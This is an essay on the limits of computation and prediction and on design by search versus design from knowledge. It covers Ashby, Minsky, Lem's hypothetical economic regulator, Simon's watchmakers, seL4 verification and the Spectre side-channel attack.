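How much a shortcut matters depends on how much computing is possible without it. Bremermann (1962) conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass.

Bremermann's argument combines two results from physics. Einstein's equation E = mc² gives one gram of matter an energy of about 9 × 10^20 ergs, which is the most a computer of that mass can use to represent information. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that a measurement lasting a time Δt can't distinguish energies closer than about h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^−27 erg-seconds. Dividing the total energy by the smallest distinguishable difference gives a rate of mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second for a gram, which Bremermann rounded up. He called the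 bound a conjecture because the argument did not deal with every complication.

By this calculation, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits. At one bit per state, it would need more than 50 million years to go through all the states of 300 switches, and longer than the age of the Earth for 310 switches.

In 1964, Ashby connected this limit with the control of systems. Fischer (2018) reports in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* that Ashby described the systems theorist as someone whose resources cannot exceed 10^100 but whose problems go far beyond that. Fischer's example is exhaustive testing. A system of 194 variables with three possible values each has close to 10^93 combinations, so testing them all would take roughly all the computation an Earth-sized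 computer could do.

The limit rules out going through too many possibilities one by one, but many tasks don't require that. If each bit of information halves the remaining possibilities, 300 bits can pick out one state of 300 switches. In a journal summary from 1965, reproduced in ashby.info's *Bremermann's limit*, Ashby calls it physically impossible to select one item from more than 10^(10^47), a far higher bound than the one on going through items one by one.

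Other cyberneticians used the limit more loosely. Fischer examines one argument that no teacher could control a class of 30 pupils because, if each pupil's brain has a billion states, the class has 10^270 joint states. He shares the ethical objection to strict control in teaching but doubts the calculation. He points out that a chess program may examine millions of lines of play while a human player considers only a few moves, because people are good at ignoring most options.

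Blind search runs into the same limit as exhaustive analysis. Bremermann calculated that 10,000 genes with two forms each have about 10^3,000 combinations, far too many for plain trial and error. Evolution must therefore have found good combinations after trying only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

### Derivable, but only by simulation

The philosopher Bedau wanted to define emergence without appealing to mysterious powers of the whole. He calls a feature of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the external conditions and the rules governing the parts, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside, including chance events.

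Two patterns in the Game of Life illustrate the definition. A glider is a group of five living cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. We can therefore work out without a simulation that it will have moved 250,000 cells after a million steps on an otherwise empty grid. The R pentomino also starts with five living cells, but it grows irregularly and produces gliders. People had to run it to find out whether it would grow forever. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

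Bedau means this as a claim about which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the system to predict a weakly emergent feature. But his evidence about the R pentomino is only that no one knows of another way to get the answer. As with Rule 30, there is no known shortcut and no proof that there isn't one.

"Only by simulation" is also hard to define for a single case. Now that someone has run the R pentomino, a program can give the number of steps it takes to settle by printing "1,103". Bedau could reply that printing a stored answer is not deriving it from the rules. Turing's theorem and Wolfram's prize question avoid the difficulty because they concern methods that must cover infinitely many cases.

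Bedau accepts that weakly emergent behaviour is predictable in principle, because anyone with the rules and the external conditions can simulate it. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues more broadly that computational irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability or emergence.

### Easy cases and coarse answers

The impossibility theorems show that every general method fails on some machine, but that machine may be one that no engineer would want to build. A program always stops if its only form of repetition is loops that run a number of times fixed in advance. Programmers who write only such programs don't face the halting problem, and they can restrict a search to these programs too. Even a system with no general shortcut can have starting states from which its behavior is easy to predict. Rule 110, another elementary cellular automaton, can carry out any computation, yet a row of all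 0s never changes.

A rough answer is also often enough, as with Ashby's star cluster. *Prediction* (2010) describes an office containing about 10^25 air molecules. After a few collisions, nobody can predict the path of any one molecule, but physicists can give approximate answers about the air as a whole.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether this also works for cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a fixed table to replace each block with a single coarse cell, either 0 or 1. They then looked for a new rule for the coarse cells. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining had to give the same result as coarse-graining first and running the new rule for one step. The coarse prediction is therefore exact,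 though it leaves out detail.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and made each coarse cell 1 only if all three cells were 1. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This works because Rule 146 produces three 1s in a row only where there were five in a row one step earlier. A solid stretch of 300 ones on a row of zeros therefore loses one cell at each end per step. After 150 steps, no three neighbouring cells are all 1, and they never will be again. The coarse rule doesn't predict the smaller patterns, which go on looking random.

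Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, but this is weaker evidence against irreducibility than it may seem. Nobody had proved that Rule 146 was irreducible. The only elementary rule they regarded as proven irreducible was Rule 110, and their simple coarse version of it is trivial. They set the coarse cell to 1 for the block 01010, which Rule 110 never produces, and to 0 for every other block, so every coarse cell stays 0 after the first coarse step.

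A physicist learns very little from this, but an engineer might find a similar result useful. If 01010 stood for a dangerous condition, the engineer would know that the machine could never enter it after the starting row, whatever that row was, even though there is no general shortcut for predicting the rest of its behaviour.

Finding a useful coarse description can require a large search. With blocks of four cells, there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to assign a 0 or 1 to every possible block. With blocks of seven, there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, made the search manageable by assigning values one block at a time and abandoning a partial assignment as soon as it led to a contradiction. They searched every pair of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells on an ordinary laptop and found 56 new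 coarse-grainings. But they found none for the 16 rules, including Rule 30, that Israeli and Goldenfeld had been unable to coarse-grain. They left open whether larger blocks would work for these rules, and how to prove that no block size does.

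## How can an engineer build a machine whose workings nobody planned?

Checking a candidate is often easier than deducing one. Nobody knows how to deduce the right coarse version of a cellular automaton from its rule, but a laptop can quickly check whether a proposed version contradicts itself. The cyberneticians' case for search applies this to machines in general. Even if an engineer can't deduce which configuration will produce the behaviour they want, they may still be able to generate configurations, test them and keep one that passes.

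Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It proposes a machine that could solve problems too hard for its builders, especially social and economic ones. Ashby thought that candidate solutions were very easy to generate and that an engineer could build the test for them. He devoted the second half of the paper to the remaining difficulty, how long the search would take.

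### Choosing what does the choosing

Ashby began by observing that any long enough random sequence contains the answer to every problem. A doodling child might happen to write cos²x + sin²x = 1. The equation has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, about 73 binary digits can specify the whole equation. A molecule of air turns left or right after each collision, so its turns give a string of binary digits. Ashby calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the digits for this equation more than 100,000 times a second.

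A child doodling at random will write cos²x + sin²x = 2 as often as cos²x + sin²x = 1. When the child learns some mathematics, it stops writing the false versions, so it produces less and selects more. Ashby concluded that getting an answer means selecting it from a set of possibilities, and that we should admire a genius for the selecting.

Ashby argued that a machine can make selections its designer did not make, because selection can happen in two stages. A gardener who picks one sieve from several has not picked out any stones, but the sieve then separates the stones from the soil. Ashby compared the objection that a machine can select only what it was built to select with a medieval engineer's argument that no machine can amplify a worker's power, because no machine gives out more work than someone puts in. A stoker uses little energy to lift coal into a furnace, but the burning coal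 then releases enough to drive a factory.

Ashby measured selections in bits. Choosing one item from N is a selection of log₂N bits, so a choice between two is one bit. Suppose someone needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection, but it brings about a much larger one, of 15.6 bits, when their secretary finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory.

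I find this example less convincing than the sieve. The secretary finds the number because the caller supplies a name, and a name that singles out one subscriber in 50,000 already carries 15.6 bits. If the caller had said only "the second one", the secretary would also have needed to know who the two plumbers were. The amplification therefore draws on information that the secretary and the directory already hold, much as the stoker draws on energy already in the coal.

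### A machine that rests only on a solution

To make the second stage automatic, Ashby used the fact that two machines that affect each other can come to rest only together, so either can keep the other from settling. The engineer therefore couples the system that needs a solution to a checker that can rest only when the wanted condition holds. Until then, the checker keeps disturbing the system.

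The lamp on the two switches is a small example. It had to stay off for two ticks and on for two. A checker watches the lamp for eight ticks at a time, and if the lamp breaks the pattern, the checker picks one of the four wirings at random. Only one wiring makes the lamp blink correctly, so the checker needs four tries on average to find it. After that the lamp keeps to the pattern, so the checker never changes the wiring again.

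Eight ticks are enough to test two switches, but a wiring of 300 switches could pass every test an engineer had time to run and still fail later. Testing is easier than deducing only when a short test covers the behaviour that matters.

Ashby also proved that if any such system settles down permanently, the wanted condition must hold, because the checker always changes state when the condition fails. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will settle, and it sets no limit on how long that might take. If a fraction p of random configurations pass the test, the search takes 1/p trials on average, which may be very many. Ashby called this property "ultrastability". To Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), an early survey of the field, it seemed little more than a machine's capacity "to search until something stops it".

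Ashby's homeostat was a working example. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another through feedback, and four needles that were supposed to stay near their central positions. A bystander could set the connections however they liked. If the needles did not settle, the homeostat switched in new electrical values until they did. Ashby took these values from a table of random numbers and put the number of combinations at about 300,000, though four units with 25 settings each have 25^4, or 390,625. He had not worked out in advance which combinations would be stable.

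Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), an introduction to one of Ashby's later papers, attributes all the novelty in the homeostat's adaptation to this random resetting. The machine had no inner tendency to organise itself, and Ashby considered such an idea superfluous. He left only the choice of combination to the search.

### Where the extra design comes from

In 1952 Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer. He meant the question to apply beyond chess, since a well-known argument for God's existence assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a collection of his papers, Ashby's answer was that a machine that can use information from its own experience may come to show more design than its builder gave it. In that case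 its true designer is the builder together with the environment that supplied the information.

A machine may gain this information only slowly from experience. A game that ends in a win, a loss or a draw yields at most log₂3 bits, or about 1.6, so a thousand games yield at most about 1,600 bits. Minsky quotes the computer scientist Allen Newell, who thought it extremely doubtful that such results held enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available.

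Arthur Samuel's checkers program got feedback on every move. It scored a position by adding up features such as mobility and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. It then compared this score with the one it reached by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to adjust the weights. Minsky considered it the outstanding game-playing program of its day, about as good as an average human player.

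Ashby was right that a machine can surpass its builder, but Samuel's program shows that the extra ability can come from computation as well as from the environment. What the program learned by looking ahead follows from the rules of checkers, which Samuel had supplied himself. A machine can therefore outplay its designer without any outside information, by working out more of what the rules imply than the designer has. Turing gave much the same explanation for why machines surprised him.

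### The cost of trying everything

Solving a real problem usually means choosing many values together. Ashby's economic examples were the best ratio of coal to oil production, the yearly investment in heavy industry and the gap between skilled and unskilled wages. If a problem has 1,000 components and each can take 100 values, there are 100^1,000 = 10^2,000 combinations. At one trial a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^1,992 years. A device that tested a million combinations every microsecond would still need about 3 × 10^1,980 years, so faster hardware hardly helps.

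If each component can be chosen separately, though, the search needs only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day. The table shows how quickly the number of trials grows between these two extremes, as more components have to be right together. It assumes that the 1,000 components fall into separate groups of equal size, and that a test can show whether a whole group is right.

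| Components in each group | Trials needed | Time at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 2 | 5 million | 58 days |
| 4 | 25 billion | About 800 years |
| 10 | 10^22 | About 3 × 10^14 years |
| 1,000 | 10^2,000 | About 3 × 10^1,992 years |

Search is therefore practical only if the groups are very small or the test gives some credit for a partly correct group. Herbert Simon later called systems near-decomposable when their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Ashby called a similar property reducibility. If one part affects a second but the second does not affect the first, the searcher can settle the first part and then the second. Ashby also thought that many variables in an economy stay constant for long periods, which would split the problem into temporary sub-problems.

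He admitted that nobody had explored this adequately, and his own examples make it look optimistic. A change in the wage gap changes the cost of mining coal, and therefore the best ratio of coal to oil. He drew encouragement from a result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on electrical switching circuits. Shannon had found that a network able to compute every possible function of its inputs would need an impractical number of parts. Yet engineers routinely built useful switching circuits, because the functions they wanted usually broke up into simpler ones.

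A first estimate of how long a search will take can also be far too high. Ashby warned of this, and his own chess example unintentionally shows it. He imagined a position with ten men on each side and about six moves for each man, and wanted the best next two moves for White, taking Black's replies into account. He counted 6^10 possibilities at each of the four steps, or 6^40 in all, which would take nearly a billion billion years to check at a million a second. But 6^10 is the number of ways to move all ten men at once. A chess player moves one man at a time, which gives about 60 choices per step and 60^4, or 13 million, in all, so the same machine would finish in 13 seconds.

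Finding one combination among 10^2,000 takes a minimum of about 6,650 yes-or-no tests, if each test halves the remaining candidates. At one test a second, that is less than two hours. But testing a single complete combination is very inefficient, because it almost always fails and rules out only that combination. To get near the minimum, an engineer needs tests that give information about many candidates at once.

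### Remedies that bring in knowledge

Ashby's first remedy was to search in a model, where trials are quicker than in the real thing. A model is worth using if translating the problem into it, searching there and translating the answer back takes less time than searching directly. For example, the astronomers Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams located Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months, while a search with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. Newton's theory let them deduce the unseen planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so they could skip most of the search.

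Constraints also reduce the number of candidates. Four separate objects can move and turn in 24 independent ways, but the four legs of a chair have only six between them, because the chair moves as one piece. Similarly, a law that determines one of the 1,000 components from the others divides the number of combinations by 100.

Past experience can help a searcher judge where solutions are likely to lie. Ashby imagined a board of 144 squares, 40 of them black, on which the searcher has to find a black square. If the black squares are scattered at random, this takes about 3.6 trials on average. But if the searcher knows that some quarters of the board are chequered and the rest are entirely white, he can tell from two neighbouring white squares that he is in a white quarter and should jump to another. The average then falls to about 2.4 trials.

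The remaining remedy was continuity, meaning that a small change in a configuration changes its performance only slightly. An aircraft designer can test a few wing shapes and estimate how the ones between them will perform. Near the speed of sound, where the airflow changes abruptly, the designer needs many more tests. Ashby thought continuity was common in nature and had made evolution much faster. Chess lacks continuity, since moving a rook by one square can turn a good position into a lost one. He therefore considered chess a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

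### Following a slope

Continuity is especially useful to a searcher who can measure a slope. Suppose a machine has 1,000 dials, each marked from 0 to 99 and each with one correct setting. If the searcher can learn only whether all the dials are correct, they may have to try all 10^2,000 combinations. Now suppose the machine also has a meter that shows the total error E, the sum of the squared distances between the dials and their correct settings.

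The searcher can now find the right settings even by making random changes. In each trial, the searcher turns a randomly chosen dial one notch in a random direction, keeps the change if E falls, and reverses it otherwise. Nearly half the trials help at first, and all the dials are right after roughly 200,000 trials.

A searcher who looks at how much E changes can do far better. If a dial stands d notches above its correct setting, turning it up by one notch changes E by (d + 1)² − d² = 2d + 1. So if E rises by 41, the dial was 20 notches too high, and if E falls by 41, it was 21 notches too low. (A dial already at 99 has to be turned down instead, which is just as informative.) The searcher needs one reading at the start and one for each dial, for a total of 1,001 readings, or about 17 minutes at one a second.

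This problem is unusually easy, since the dials don't interact and the searcher knows the meter's formula. In a typical problem, the slope gives only the direction to move from the current position, so the searcher has to measure it again after each step. Even then, Minsky pointed out, the effort of finding the steepest direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

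Training a neural network takes even less computation. A program can use the network's arithmetic to calculate the slopes for all the weights together, in about the time it takes to run the network a few times, instead of testing each weight separately. The search uses complete knowledge of how the units are connected, but nobody knows what the finished weights will contribute to the whole.

Minsky nevertheless had serious doubts about hill-climbing, his term for this kind of search. It can get stuck on a small peak when a higher one lies elsewhere. He thought finding any significant peak at all was a worse problem for really difficult tasks. In what he called the mesa phenomenon, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one. The landscape then consists of flat areas separated by cliffs, and a searcher who takes small steps wanders without learning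 anything.

The idealised neurons of McCulloch and Pitts have this defect because they either fire or don't. Slightly strengthening a connection usually changes nothing and occasionally flips the output. Most units in modern networks respond gradually over at least part of their range, so the search can tell which small adjustments improve the result. Minsky doubted that any single simple mechanism, such as hill-climbing, could produce an efficient and general problem-solver. The large networks that engineers now train by gradient descent are evidence against his view, but engineers first had to build networks in which small changes usually have small effects.

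### A program that wrote programs

Computer programs are full of mesas, because changing a single instruction often makes a program useless. In 1958 Friedberg described in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* an attempt to have a machine learn to program a very simple simulated computer. As Minsky explains, the machine generated a random program of 64 instructions, ran it and recorded whether it had done the task. One task was to read two stored bits and put a 1 in a given place only if both were 1. Each success made that program's instructions more likely to appear in the same positions in later programs.

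*Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports that the machine failed several hundred thousand times before it first succeeded at one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. Two such tasks combined would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computer time, because the numbers multiply as they did in Ashby's calculation of 10^2,000. If one random program in 300,000 does the first task and one in 300,000 does the second, only about one in 90 billion does both. If the machine could test the two tasks separately, it would need only about 600,000 trials.

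According to Minsky, the machine took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. A method that learns from its successes can do worse than chance if it changes one instruction at a time, because most programs that differ from a useless one by a single instruction are also useless. Choosing each program independently at random would have tried a wider variety of programs.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, then made a series of changes and compared machines that scored instructions with machines that did not. They concluded that scoring can help. Minsky disagreed, because even the improved machine did slightly worse than chance. He thought the changes had helped only by making the search more random. Both sides agreed that it helps to divide a problem into parts and solve them in order of difficulty, but Minsky noted that the successful demonstration of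 this used no scoring.

Minsky blamed the failure of Friedberg's machine on what he called the credit-assignment problem. If a million decisions lead to a win at chess, giving each of them a millionth of the credit teaches the machine very little. An instruction in a program is useful only in combination with others, so the credit for a success belongs to a whole group of instructions. Engineers training a neural network can use the slopes to divide the blame for an error among the weights, but Friedberg's machine had no comparable method. Its results are good evidence against rewarding isolated instructions, but they provide little evidence about a search that keeps and recombines larger pieces of a program.

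### No search is best for every problem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that some knowledge of the problem is indispensable. In their framework, a problem is a function f that gives each configuration a cost, and there are finitely many configurations and possible costs. A search algorithm is a rule that uses the results so far to choose the next untried configuration. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of trials m and any sequence y of m costs,

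Σ P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over all possible problems f. Averaged over every problem, all algorithms therefore do equally well, however one scores their results. On that average, hill-climbing is no better at finding a maximum than an algorithm that always goes downhill, and neither beats random search.

An example with three configurations, A, B and C, shows why. If each can pass or fail, there are eight possible problems. Suppose a searcher tries A and it fails. Four problems are still possible, and B passes in two of them, as does C. A's failure therefore gives no reason to try one before the other, and every rule for choosing the second trial does equally well. But if the engineer knows that exactly two neighbouring configurations pass, either A and B or B and C, then B passes in both cases, and trying it first ends the search in one trial.

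The average includes many problems that no engineer will ever meet. Twenty two-way switches have about a million configurations, so there are about 2^1,000,000 ways to decide which configurations pass. Almost none of these ways has a description much shorter than a complete list of the results, by the counting argument that Kolmogorov and Chaitin used for strings. Problems from physical machines are usually far more regular.

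Wolpert and Macready agree that the problems people face are not a uniform sample, but they argue that the existence of some structure doesn't by itself justify a particular algorithm. The engineer has to know what the structure is and choose an algorithm that exploits it. Wolpert and Macready also prove similar theorems that average over possible kinds of structure. Smith questions whether it follows that there can be no general-purpose optimiser.

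The theorems allow for a search method that works on most problems people care about, as long as those problems have something in common. The common feature can be very simple, such as similar configurations usually performing similarly. An engineer can know this without understanding how any of the configurations works. Search therefore also requires knowledge, but this can be knowledge of how performance varies between configurations, while knowledge-based design requires knowing what each part will contribute.

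### A black box in charge of an economy

Ashby had proposed connecting his problem-solver to the real economy. His example was a request for an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. The solver would reject one state of society after another until one met these conditions.

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem, a Polish writer best known for the novel *Solaris*, considered what it would be like to live under a similar machine. He expected biology to become highly valuable to engineers. His economic regulator is a black box so complex that it is "indescribable", and he held that nobody can know its algorithm. Its builders could not know the consequences of its decisions in advance, so it would have to learn from its mistakes, which might include a series of terrible economic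 crises. Unlike trials with a table of random numbers, these trials can make millions of people miserable, because the system under test is their society.

The regulator's instructions might also conflict, for instance if it has to automate production and reduce unemployment at once. It can choose only among states that the economy can reach. Lem compared this to evolution, which can make animals larger or more agile but can't make a whale as agile as a flea. If no reachable state meets all of Ashby's conditions, his solver will disturb society indefinitely.

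Lem's main worry was a regulator that succeeds. Suppose population growth threatens the standard of living, and the regulator must report its plans to a board of human advisers. It detects that births fall as more people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, so it proposes promoting the medicine. The advisers test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility. But the medicine causes a genetic mutation that reduces fertility when combined with another mutation, which is caused by a popular baldness treatment. The animals had not received that treatment. The regulator has not hidden any of this from the advisers, because it has found only a correlation and has no information about genes.

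Lem suggested that a century later, every sixth child might grow a short tail as a side effect of prosperity. Ashby's list of conditions doesn't mention tails, so it would not rule this out. A search keeps whatever passes the test, and people who don't understand the machine will find it hard to guess what the test has left out. Lem concluded that scientists should use such black boxes to study models of society and leave the decisions to people.

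### Evolution as a tinkerer

Ashby saw a close formal similarity between natural selection and his problem-solver, but they search differently. The homeostat replaces a failed combination with a new random one and keeps nothing from earlier attempts, which is practical with about 300,000 combinations but hopeless with 10^2,000. Evolution changes a small part of an organism that already works, so it can build up improvements over many generations. Minsky added that heredity has specialised mechanisms, such as the exchange of stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes, which he thought could keep groups of useful genes together.

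The biologist François Jacob called this way of working tinkering in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). He objected to the common comparison of natural selection with an engineer because an engineer works to a preconceived plan, which evolution doesn't have, in a passage reproduced in Sandwalk's *Evolution as Tinkering* (2008). A tinkerer uses whatever is lying around. Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017) quotes his examples of an old bicycle wheel that becomes a roulette wheel and a broken chair that becomes the cabinet of a radio. Similarly, two of the three small bones in the mammalian ear come from bones that formed the jaw joint in earlier animals.

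*Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution* traces this comparison back to Darwin, who used it to describe how evolution proceeds. Jacob later connected it with the imperfections of living things. We should expect such imperfections from a search that can only modify what it already has. Every intermediate form has to survive, so evolution can't dismantle a working organ and wait many generations for a better one.

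Engineers are free of this restriction. LINGUIST List's *Evolution as tinkerer, not engineer* quotes Jacob's remark that the electric bulb does not derive from the candle. An engineer who knows that a current can heat a thin wire until it glows can start again with new materials. A tinkerer who began with a candle would have to reach the bulb through small changes, and every version along the way would have to give light.

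## Where does design from knowledge succeed, and where has it lost to search?

Engineers who start from knowledge have built things far more complex than the light bulb. A modern processor contains billions of tiny electronic switches called transistors, and it mostly does what its designers predicted. Nobody could list its states or test it on every input, so the designers must have found a way around the problem that worried the cyberneticians.

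### Eight checks instead of 10^38

The circuit that adds two numbers shows how they do it. A computer stores numbers in binary, and in each column the circuit has to add two digits and a carry from the column before. The module for one column takes digits a and b and a carry c, and returns a sum digit s and a new carry d such that

a + b + c = 2d + s.

Three inputs have only eight combinations, so an engineer can check them all. For example, 1 + 1 + 1 is 3, so s and d must both be 1.

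Sixty-four of these modules in a row, each passing its carry to the next, can add two 64-digit binary numbers. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of such numbers, and testing them all at a billion billion a second would take ten trillion years. But the engineer can multiply the first column's equation by 1, the second's by 2, the third's by 4 and so on, then add all 64 together. Every carry between columns appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the output, including any final carry, equal to the sum of the two inputs. With this algebra, checking the eight possible inputs to a module is enough to show that the whole adder works for every pair of numbers.

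An engineer who uses the adder needs only that last equation, which is its specification. The wires that carry the numbers in and out are its interface, and everything behind them can stay hidden. Someone can replace the row of modules with a faster circuit without changing anything else in the processor, as long as the new circuit meets the same specification and delivers its answer in time.

Designers repeat this at every level. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes a computer as a tower of abstractions, from electrons through circuits and processor instructions to programming languages. A programmer who writes an addition relies on the processor's add instruction. The designer of that instruction relied on the adder circuit, and the designer of the adder relied on the transistors. Each works from a short description of the layer below.

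So processor designers don't predict arbitrary machines. They restrict themselves to the rare ones that have shortcuts, and put the shortcuts in on purpose.

### Simon's two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem-solving, explained why such machines are easier to build. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) started with a definition close to the cyberneticians'. He called a system complex if its many parts interact in such a way that inferring the properties of the whole is "not a trivial matter", even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. But he thought most complex systems in nature are hierarchies, made of subsystems that have their own subsystems.

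Herbert Simon illustrated the advantage of stable subassemblies with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has 111 assemblies to complete, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

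Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds a part, and E(n) the average number of additions needed to finish an assembly of n parts. To finish, he has to get n − 1 parts together and add one more, and with probability p he then has to start over. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p × E(n), which works out as

E(n) = ((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p.

Tempus needs E(1,000) additions per watch and Hora needs 111 × E(10).

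| Chance of interruption per part | Tempus's additions | Hora's additions | Tempus's work relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | About 1,970 times |
| 1 in 50 | 30 billion | 1,243 | About 24 million times |

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora at an interruption rate of 1 in 100, which is roughly double the exact figure. He counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, but nine in ten attempts succeed and take all ten parts. The correction doesn't affect his argument, though the table also shows that subassemblies add a little unnecessary work when there are no interruptions.

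Simon meant the story mainly as an account of evolution, in which parts come together by chance and stable combinations survive. He also thought human problem-solving is trial and error guided by signs of progress, as in Ashby's search that settles one component at a time. Stable subassemblies therefore help a search as much as they help a designer, and hierarchies in nature aren't evidence for one method over the other.

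Near-decomposability is more useful to a designer because it concerns what one has to know about the other parts. Simon's example was a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose the building has two rooms of two cubicles each, every cubicle borders one in the other room, and heat passes through a partition a hundred times as easily as through a wall. One room's cubicles start at 30° and 10°, and the other's at 12° and 8°. If temperature differences within a room halve every 20 minutes, differences between the rooms take about 33 hours to halve. After three hours, the temperature is almost uniform within each room, close to 20° in one and 10° in the other. The whole building approaches 15° over the following days.

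In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the other didn't exist. In the long run, the other room matters only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. Similarly, an interface lets the rest of the machine affect a module only through a few known quantities.

Simon accepted that very few conceivable systems have this property, but argued that we often meet ones that do because hierarchies are the complex forms that had time to evolve. He noted an exception in the economy, where consumption is strongly linked to most industries, so Ashby's hope of solving economic problems one piece at a time would have been hard to fulfill there.

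### What it costs to prove a program correct

Software engineers have applied the kind of reasoning used for the adder to some much larger systems. seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal version of an operating system's kernel, which is the program that controls the hardware on behalf of all other programs. A single mistake in it can do serious damage. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that its roughly 10,000 lines of code meet their specification for every possible sequence of inputs.

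*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proof's two main steps. The first shows that a detailed design does only what an abstract specification allows, and the second shows that the finished code does only what the detailed design allows. A computer checks every line of both steps. Later proofs showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or altering one another's data without permission, and that the machine code matches the source code.

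Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took another 20.5, of which nine went into tools that other projects could use. The total cost was $362 per line of code. Student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the code. The proof revealed another 144 that testing had missed. Many were simple typing errors, and others were subtle.

Most of the effort on the kernel's own proofs went into the first step, and four-fifths of that effort went into establishing invariants, which are statements about the kernel's state that every operation must keep true. The developers had made the kernel so small that its parts depend heavily on one another, so they couldn't treat the parts separately. Adding one large feature that affected many parts took up to two more person-years of proof work.

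Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, report that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length. If so, dividing a specification into ten separate, equal parts cuts the work to a tenth, since 10 × (n/10)² = n²/10. This assumes that the interfaces are simple and that proving the modules work together takes little effort. Their system, LionsOS, puts small single-purpose modules on top of seL4 for this reason, but they have left its verification for later. They also limit it to devices such as cars and aircraft, where the designer knows in advance what the system has to do.

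The seL4 proof assumes rather than proves that the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware work correctly, according to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) adds that the proof doesn't cover complex tasks such as memory management, because they lie outside the kernel. More than a decade after the proof, few products use seL4, as Heiser and colleagues admit, because it provides so little that building anything on it takes deep expertise.

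CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program prescribes. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites both systems as evidence that engineers can build components to this standard, but describes the cost as too high for whole applications. It recommends proving selected properties of individual modules instead.

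### A leak between the layers

*Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that one program could make a processor reveal another program's secrets. A fast processor predicts which instructions it will need, executes them early, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Designers had thought this was harmless because a wrong prediction leaves the processor's official state unchanged.

But a wrong guess can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A program can then time its own requests to find out what is in the cache, and so learn something about data it isn't allowed to read. The researchers used this method to read the entire memory of a test program they had set up as the target.

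The processor's specification describes its registers and memory but omits the cache, so the same specified state can occur with many different cache contents. The experimenter who recorded the pendulum's angle without its velocity made the same mistake. Mcilroy and colleagues show that a processor can meet the usual definition of correctness and still leak information through timing, because that definition doesn't restrict how long operations take.

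McIlroy and colleagues, who worked at Google on the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages, tried to block the leaks in software. One remedy made a standard set of test programs run 2.8 times slower, and the team found no software defence against one variant of the attack. Chrome's developers eventually put different websites in separate processes to limit the valuable data an attack could reach. The flaw affected billions of processors, and experts had overlooked it for decades.

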